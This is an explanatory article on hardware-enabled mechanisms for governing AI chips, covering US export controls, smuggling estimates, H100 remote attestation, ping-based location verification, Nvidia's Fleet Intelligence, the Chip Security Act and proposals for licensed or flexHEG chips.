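# Hardware-enabled governance: security features on AI chips for enforcing and verifying rules

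## AI chips, export controls and how a chip proves what it is

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a security feature in or attached to an AI chip that helps verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes a reported smuggling case of the kind HEMs are meant to address. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China in breach of US export controls. If each chip had contained a feature that answers messages from a trusted server with signed replies, the replies from China would have arrived too slowly to confirm that the chips were still in Malaysia, or would have stopped, and someone could have investigated. Other proposed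 features go further and prevent a chip from running unless it holds a current permit.

### Why regulators look at chips

Chips are one of the few physical things a government can use to influence who builds advanced AI. Unlike code and data, they can't be copied in seconds, and a developer needs a great many of them. OpenAI used about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the main kind of AI chip) to train GPT-4 in 2023, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and a single leading model could take millions by 2030. Purchases and shipments that large leave invoices and customs records, and officials can count the chips.

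CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which introduced the term "on-chip governance" for this approach, notes that the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips lies within a small number of allied countries. Only those countries would have to coordinate to put a given feature on every such chip. Their coordination would not cover chips made outside that supply chain, though. China is building its own supply chain, and Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that the US decision to sell it the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, has changed that.

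### The US controls since 2022

The modern controls date from October 2022. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, added two entries to its list of controlled goods: 3A090 for specified high-performance chips, and 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send either to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS cited China's military modernisation, including the simulation of nuclear weapons, and its use of AI for surveillance. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the Chip Security Act, a proposed law on detecting the diversion of exported chips, would cover goods under the same two entries.

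Washington has since tightened and loosened the controls several times. In October 2023 BIS tightened the rules and extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries that it suspected of passing chips to China. It also asked industry for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities, and suggested that it might exempt chips with such features. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, which the company had designed to comply with the earlier limits, in April 2025 and relented in July. The H200 decision loosened the controls further.

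Export controls then tightened again on November 19, 2026, when a rule took effect requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS now also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion.

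Export controls depend on knowing where chips go, but BIS mostly loses sight of them after the first sale. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and factories outside the United States make most of the chips that US firms sell abroad. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner lists BIS's sources of information: trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers overseas. Exporters screen customers against the Entity List, a government blacklist. But CNAS observes that a smuggler can set up a new shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose one and list it.

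Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for at a single customer that was already under scrutiny.

### How many chips got through

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar median estimate of 466,000 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI also converts the total into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. That median is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power for AI.

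The interval is wide because the researchers combined two uncertain estimates of the same quantity. The first starts from public allegations of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for exaggeration, and scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The second starts from the grey market inside China and multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

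The weak point of the estimate is the scaling up from public cases to all smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, a figure it bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for anything from a tenth to well over half. If the true share is near the top of that range, the public cases cover most of the smuggling. If it is a tenth, smuggling may supply more of China's AI computing power than legal channels do. Two of the public cases, Megaspeed and an indictment concerning employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly nine tenths of the alleged total. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. US prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers went to a front company, but they state outright only that $510 million worth reached China.

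Epoch AI's market model of chip smuggling draws heavily on CNAS (2025), so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it might seem. CNAS put smuggling in 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Shipment-level records show much less. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, and regards that as almost certainly an undercount. Smuggling probably runs to hundreds of thousands of chips, but any more exact figure depends on modelling choices.

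Chinese companies can also get computing power without smuggling, by renting chips in other countries' data centres, which in many cases has been legal until now. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A rented chip is at its declared location, so a feature that reports only location would not flag it.

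### What has to be inside the chip

An official can trust a message from a distant chip only if the chip's owner could not have faked it. The components that make this possible come from ordinary computer security, and Nvidia's data-centre chips already have them, but Nvidia publishes little about how they work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs their design in the H100, partly from intercepted traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip.

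During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret number, the Device Identity Key, into fuses in each chip. Nobody can change it afterwards, and only a dedicated security processor on the chip can read it. The chip signs with this key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm the signature but can't produce one.

The next part is signed firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that runs the chip's controllers, and an owner who could replace it could make the chip report anything. To prevent this, when the chip powers up, a small processor starts from code that is fixed in the silicon. This code checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, that piece checks the next, and so on. The fixed code and the fused key are the chip's root of trust, meaning that every other security feature depends on them. If someone extracts the key or subverts the code,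 none of the later checks can be trusted.

Firmware that Nvidia signed three years ago still has a valid signature, even if researchers have since found a security flaw in it. An owner can try to exploit the flaw by loading the old version, which is called a rollback attack. Chip designers commonly block this with a version counter that can only go up, so that the chip won't boot anything older. A remote checker can also catch outdated software, because Nvidia revokes versions that it no longer considers safe. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users whose check fails for this reason to switch to an unrevoked version, but whoever ran the check still decides how to respond. Under the design in CNAS's January 2024 report, a hardened security module would instead block the chip from operating until its firmware was up to date.

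### One attestation, step by step

Remote attestation puts these parts to work. It is a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and the state of its firmware to a distant checker. On the H100, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the exchange runs roughly like this:

1. The checker collects the chip's certificates, which form a chain of five. Nvidia's root certificate vouches for the ones below it, down to the certificate for this chip's device key, which in turn vouches for the key that will sign the report. The checker uses its own copy of the root, so that a doctored driver can't substitute a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
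2. The checker sends the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce, and asks for a report.
3. The chip assembles its measurements. These are 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the original changes. The chip signs the measurements together with the random number.
4. The checker confirms the signature and the random number. An owner who recorded a good report last month and replays it now will fail here, because the old report contains the wrong number.
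5. The checker downloads Nvidia's reference values for the driver and firmware versions that the chip reported, and compares them with the measurements one by one. Any mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

As a further safeguard, the chip makes its signing key by mixing the fused secret with measurements of the firmware it has just loaded, which ties the key to that firmware as well as to the individual chip.

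A successful run proves that a particular, genuine Nvidia chip has just responded and is running firmware and drivers that Nvidia recognises. A regulator would also want to know where the chip is, who is using it and for what, but the report doesn't include this. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists the missing location among the limits of Nvidia's scheme. The certificates identify a device, and linking it to a company takes a separate register of who bought what. The hashes cover the chip's own firmware and settings, so a chip that models proteins can return the same measurements as one that trains a language model.

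Attestation can also cover the software that a customer loads. In confidential computing, the hardware encrypts the customer's work so that even the data centre's operator can't read it, and the main processor adds its own signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party verifies this measurement together with the AI chip's attestation. Proposals for chips that prove what they have computed build on this kind of attestation.

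Nvidia installs the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service, so anyone who relies on the result must trust Nvidia. That may suit a US export official, but a Chinese official checking American compliance with a treaty would presumably want a method that doesn't depend on Nvidia.

### Where such checks already run

This kind of hardware is already common. Apple's iPhones use it to block unauthorised apps and operating systems. Many video games use a trusted platform module, a small security device in a PC, to catch cheats, and Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia distributes an open-source toolkit for GPU attestation that works with or without confidential computing. Some firms sell "operating licenses" that let them switch off certain chip features remotely, according to CNAS. The US National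 Security Agency's Clipper chip is a less encouraging precedent, because it was supposed to improve security but contained a back door for government officials.

Most of these products protect the owner or the customer from somebody else. In export enforcement, the person holding the chip may be the one trying to defeat its security, and may have the time and tools to do it. CNAS concedes that commercial chips are generally not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

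### Identify, locate, meter, restrict

Proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) can be sorted by what they do. A mechanism can identify a chip, as attestation does, or locate it, for instance by timing its replies. It can also meter the chip by counting how much computation it has done, or restrict it by slowing it, cutting its fast connections to other chips or turning it off.

Identifying or locating a chip only gives officials information, and a person still has to decide how to act on it. Restricting a chip enforces the rule directly, without anyone having to visit the data centre. Metering can do either, since the count may go into a report or may run down a licence until the chip slows or stops. A mistaken restriction is more serious than a false alarm about location, because it could halt a paying customer's data centre rather than just prompt an inspection.

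People who have studied these mechanisms fall into roughly three camps. The first favours starting with location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that checks based on signal delay seem feasible and relatively cheap, and would likely help enforcement. The second wants chips that need a licence to run, or that carry a sealed, programmable processor to check agreed rules (a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG), arguing that a report alone can't stop someone using a smuggled chip or verify compliance with a treaty. The third is critical of tracking. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, for example, argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that knowing where a chip is has little value without knowing who is using it.

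## The case for checking where exported chips are

Supporters of location checks expect them to reduce smuggling, not end it. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible. Feldgoise describes the realistic goal as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings so that they divert fewer chips later. BIS needs to know which buildings to visit because its resources are limited. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes them as so constrained that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible.

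AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Location checks would have given BIS a reason to ask the company where its chips had gone, perhaps before later shipments left.

The checks also require little from chipmakers. Nvidia's chips can already sign messages, so IAPS judged in 2024 that designers could probably add the feature in software alone. It expected a system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A signed reply shows which chip answered and roughly how far away it is, and carries no information about the model or data the chip is processing. IAPS also makes the commercial argument that officials would have less need for bans or licence requirements covering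 whole countries if they could confirm where chips are.

### How a timed reply limits distance

CSET calls the method ping-based location verification. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, as in attestation, and measures how long the chip takes to return it signed. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

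distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The processing time is how long the chip takes to sign, and the division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 2 milliseconds, and ignore the processing time. The signal can have travelled at most 400 km in total through optical fibre, so the chip is within 200 km of the server. It therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and more than 17 even over a straight link at the speed of light in a vacuum.

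A chip's owner can make a nearby chip look distant by delaying the reply or routing it through another continent, but making a distant chip look nearby would require a signal faster than light. Putting a second computer next to the server to answer for the chip wouldn't help. That computer would receive the random number almost at once, but without the key it would have to get the signature from the chip in Shenzhen, which would add the same 26 milliseconds. This assumes that nobody has extracted the key from the chip.

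A late reply doesn't show that a chip is in China. A reply after 30 milliseconds means the chip is within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes Shenzhen, but a chip in Singapore on a congested line could reply just as late. The checker can ping the chip many times and keep the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to rule out China. It can also use several servers. The reply time to each server limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

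Small timing errors matter because each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 100 km. If the checker assumes that a chip needs 5 milliseconds to sign when it needs only 2, the circle will be 300 km too small, and a chip outside it could pass. The safe choice is to subtract only the shortest possible signing time.

Internet routes are also indirect, and the equipment along them adds delay, so chips usually look further away than they are. One remedy is to build more servers. For a data centre and a server side by side 100 km from the Chinese border, only a reply in under a millisecond rules China out. IAPS acknowledges that deciding where to put the servers is not trivial. The other remedy is to assume the slower speeds typical of the public internet, which gives smaller circles but weakens the guarantee. IAPS points out that an owner could use dark fibre, private cable without the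 usual congestion and detours, to return replies faster than the checker expects. A distant chip might then seem closer than it is. Assuming the physical speed limit instead avoids this problem but gives a less precise location.

IAPS puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 km to 1,000 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to CSET a best-case figure of about 20 miles (32 km), which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. That is too coarse to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait, but easily precise enough to tell Singapore from China. IAPS separates finding a chip anywhere in the world, which it says still has unresolved difficulties, from confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country, which it says is probably worth doing as soon as possible.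 A later IAPS brief, which drew on interviews with seven academics but doesn't claim to speak for them, calls the approach practical for enforcing export controls.

### Why CSET settled on pings and inspections

CSET compared five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and pings met all four requirements. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

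The IAPS figures help explain why pings did better than far more precise geolocation methods. GPS can place a device within about 3 metres, but equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals, and the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Methods that use phone masts or wifi routers can be accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in a city, but they rely on insecure public infrastructure and typically require an antenna on the chip. IAPS thinks these methods may be good enough for a company that is very worried about being caught, but smugglers have already accepted that risk.

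CSET compared inspections and pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. According to Tavenner, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. With so many scenarios, it is unlikely that one badly chosen number produced the ranking, but it could still be wrong if all the scenarios share an error, such as a mistaken assumption about how smugglers would respond to the system. CSET would keep inspections for following up leads, since a ping can't show what is inside a building.

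CSET is less enthusiastic than IAPS. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. It expects the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, though Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling those higher costs would deter. CSET and IAPS may disagree less about the cost of the checks than it seems, because IAPS's estimate covers setting up and maintaining the technical system and presumably leaves out the investigators who would have to act on its alerts.

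CSET wants a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. If each new owner had that duty instead, a smuggler who bought a chip would be responsible for reporting the smuggling. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It recommends letting companies choose their method at first. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the best method or leave the choice open.

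### Silent chips, false locations and rented chips

The simplest way for an owner to defeat a ping is to disconnect the chip from the internet or switch it off. The checker then learns nothing about where the chip is. A missing response is a useful lead only if someone knows that the chip exists and where it should be, so IAPS wants a central register of chips alongside the pings. It compares this to the registers that let mobile networks refuse stolen phones.

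Chips also miss checks for innocent reasons. They break, sit in storage or run in networks that their owners keep off the internet. If that happens often, smuggled chips will be hard to pick out. IAPS suggests that regulators would probably monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper. This should help, because it is much more suspicious for 2,000 chips from one order to stop responding in the same month than for one chip to. A trial of the kind CSET recommends could measure how often chips that haven't been smuggled miss a check.

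Meanwhile, a disconnected chip can go on training models in China, which is why some people want chips that can't run without a licence.

An owner might instead try to fake a location by tampering with the chip, the servers or the links between them. IAPS accepts that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could manipulate delay-based checks. It argues that a register would make this much harder for large numbers of chips, so that probably few actors other than states would try. Much of the known smuggling has involved shell companies and resellers, who would struggle to do this at scale without help. If the Chinese government helped them, the checks would be far less reliable.

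Remote rental is a harder problem for supporters, because better measurements can't solve it. In an example from Tech Policy Press, a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company, or it could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies targets this gap. To apply it, officials need to know who a data centre's customers are, which they'll have to learn from contracts and records. A location check provides only an address, though that at least identifies the operator to question. Nvidia has said that it is applying the rule worldwide and supports legislation to give it an explicit basis in statute. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes the consequences for Nvidia's partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore.

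### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has moved some way towards location checks without a law requiring them. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

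Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance service. Nvidia's technical introduction describes a small open-source program that customers install on their servers. It streams readings such as temperature, power use, utilisation and hardware errors to a free cloud service that Nvidia runs. Each day, or on demand, it also collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. The introduction doesn't mention export controls or timed replies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses server readings and communication delay to judge whether a chip is where it should be.

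Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of data-centre GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but its attestation works only on the newer two. The service therefore does not obtain signed proof of identity from Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, some of the most important chips for export enforcement. This limit seems to lie in the service, since the H100 can produce signed reports. The service also collects more than a ping would, including utilisation figures that reveal how busy a customer's chips are, although Nvidia says that the program gathers only machine readings and that anyone can inspect its source code.

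Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional at first. Nvidia then required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions from the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said that it would continue its own checks at customers' sites.

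Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 GPUs by then, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The announcement also leaves open how the tool establishes a chip's location, whether customers must enrol chips they already own, and what happens if a customer refuses. A shell company that buys from a reseller, like the one in CNAS's Malaysian example, might never count as a neocloud. Nvidia runs the service and profits from the sales, whereas CSET wants an independent operator for such systems.

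### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on May 15, Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The sponsors wanted chipmakers to build location verification into advanced chips before exporting them. According to CSIS, the Senate bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

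The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it says that within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary must require covered chips that go abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. This duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and covers only techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Commerce would choose from about four options, including pings and periodic on-site audits, and one would be enough.

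Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so the owner could prepare for them, as the smuggler in CNAS's example did. Rehman also complains that the committee's deadlines are longer than those in the 2025 version. The one-year deadline, though, matches what IAPS considers possible. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that could be in place in about that time.

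The bill covers only feasible techniques, so much of the argument has been about whether location checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former particle physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary in favour of the bill, mentions a later demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s.

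Foster also says that Nvidia privately agrees with him. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives reacted to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. This is one sponsor's recollection of a conversation, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

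Nvidia's announcement of November 30 is stronger evidence, because the company now publicly describes its own tool as a way to verify where chips are. That makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for cooperative customers. A better objection is that location checks are untested, since a demonstration on H100s and a tool that willing customers install don't show how well the checks would work against a smuggler trying to defeat them.

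Some opponents object on grounds of security rather than feasibility. Nvidia, for example, has warned against backdoors and kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids both, but the wording it cites only limits what the bill may be construed as requiring.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other China-focused measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The main remaining obstacle was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. On December 3 he signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

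Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures and needed only Scott's approval. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not voted on it. Faisal says the Chip Security Act directs Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps that choice, Commerce could comply by requiring only inventory tools, which CSET rejected as insufficiently secure.

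## The case for chips that need permission to run or prove what they ran

Even perfect location checks would not stop smuggled chips from running or detect when chips are rented to a company that US rules exclude. Some people therefore want chips that stop working for unauthorized users, or that can prove what they have been used for.

The argument is even stronger for an agreement between rivals. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying, but inspectors who saw enough to check might also learn how the other side's models worked. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that a neutral inspector who reported only the verdict would solve this, but that the major powers would struggle to find one they all trust. They propose having the hardware do the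 inspection instead. In principle, software could do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim about a computation is true without revealing anything else, but *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI so far.

Human inspectors may be enough to verify agreements about AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that, with enough political will, greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace technical mechanisms that don't exist yet. Petrie and colleagues concede that their hardware might be unnecessary between states that trust each other enough. The hardware is most useful to rivals who won't show inspectors their code but will accept a sealed device in their data centres.

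### Offline licensing

In January 2024 Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. BIS had asked industry three months earlier which hardware features might justify exempting a chip from export controls. The paper took up that question and proposed two features.

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a short file, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, that permits one chip a set amount of use. The owner can carry it into the data centre on a memory stick, so the chip never has to go online. The chip checks the signature, adds the permitted amount to a counter and runs the counter down as it works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip slows or stops until the owner supplies another licence. Each licence works only once, so an owner cannot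 keep reloading the same file. A smuggled chip would keep running until its licence ran out, and the issuer could then refuse to provide another.

A chip's permission to run can cover a period of time or an amount of computation. A time limit needs a clock that the owner can't stop or turn back. A computation limit doesn't need such a clock, but it lets an owner leave chips idle and save up their allowance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests requiring usage reports to catch such hoarding.

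Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, it does:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²¹ operations

If each monthly licence lets one chip perform about 10²¹ operations, a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 10,000 licences, whether the developer uses 10,000 chips for a month or 1,000 chips for ten months. A regulator who issued only 500 licences to a customer would therefore know that the customer couldn't complete such a run on those chips. However, a cloud company that used 10,000 chips to answer chatbot queries would also need 10,000 licences a month, so a count of operations doesn't show what they were for.

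### The fixed set

RAND's other proposal, the fixed set, makes large training runs impractical without affecting most other uses. The manufacturer assigns each chip to a small group. Chips can exchange data at full speed within their group, but only slowly with anything outside it. One way to enforce this, which Petrie and Aarne describe, is to encrypt the fast traffic so that only chips in the group can decrypt it.

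The fixed set works because training across many chips moves far more data than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart, who credit RAND with the approach, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. If the outside link carries one megabyte a second, a service that produces 10,000 words a second needs about a twentieth of that. But if several sets trained a model with 100 billion parameters together, each would have to send around 200 gigabytes of updates after every training step, which would take more than two days. One set working alone would need over six years to do 10²⁵ operations, based on the figures above.

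But developers are getting better at training with less communication, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. Compressing the updates a thousandfold would cut the two-day exchange to a few minutes. A bandwidth limit that works today might be too high in a few years, and a limit fixed in hardware would be hard to tighten.

RAND's paper proposes that chips with suitable features could be exempted from export controls that would otherwise apply to them. CNAS's December 2024 paper is more cautious. Under its proposal, Commerce would define a set of features and exempt chips that have them only from new restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would also leave existing controls in place and extend them only to less secure chips. All three proposals give chipmakers a commercial reason to add features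 that their customers aren't asking for. That incentive weakens whenever Washington loosens the controls without requiring such features, as it did for the H20 and the H200.

### CNAS's security module

*Secure, Governable Chips*, which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for CNAS in the same month as RAND's paper, proposes putting the licence check in the security module that also keeps a chip's firmware up to date. An official could refuse to renew a licence if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. CNAS would apply this mainly to data-centre chips, and it favours licences and voluntary proofs over secret monitoring.

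CNAS proposes introducing the features in stages. Chipmakers could start with a firmware update that ties exported chips to the terms of their export licences, as an extra precaution for shipments to places with a high risk of diversion. Next they would make chips tamper-evident, so that inspectors could detect any interference. Later generations would resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve the necessary hardware security in 18 months to four years. If they had started when the report came out, they would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028.

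Most of the recommendations are meant to get firms to start building these mechanisms. CNAS wanted an executive order to set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with the aim of putting them in every export-controlled data-centre chip. Commerce would promise chipmakers future access to export markets if they built specified features, an incentive that would cost no public money. It would also grant export licences country by country according to how secure a chip was. The government would pay outsiders to find flaws, perhaps starting with a public prize for breaking the security of current chips. Officials wouldn't have to use the mechanisms as soon as they were installed. CNAS values them partly because a government that discovered an urgent danger could act through chips already in place instead of waiting years for new ones.

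### Thousands of locks on one chip

If a chip has only one licence check, an attacker needs to defeat only that one. Petrie earlier proposed a licence check in firmware as the quickest option to deploy. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on firmware, in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, so that it accepts a forged one. The later *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more secure option for future chips, in which thousands of small circuits called security blocks each check for permission independently.

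Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as sending data left or right. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, who signs and returns it. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance is zero, the block disables the operation it controls, and the chip's results become useless. The default has to be "off" because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown location.

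Petrie argues that this design favors the defender, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits next to them. In most computer security, an attacker needs only one attack to succeed. The blocks hold only a public key, so there is no secret to extract. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

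Having many blocks on a chip helps only against attacks that must be repeated on each block. If every block has the same logical flaw, one attack may defeat them all, so Petrie wants several independent designs on each chip, including some that don't rely on the usual cryptography. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could license any chip without touching the blocks, so Petrie suggests splitting control of the key among several parties. The blocks can also cause problems for honest owners, since a power cut erases any remaining allowance and a faulty block could stop a legitimate customer's chip.

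### FlexHEG

All these licences control whether or how much a chip runs, but not what it computes. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is meant to control that too. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple set out the idea in a three-part April 2025 report for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder.

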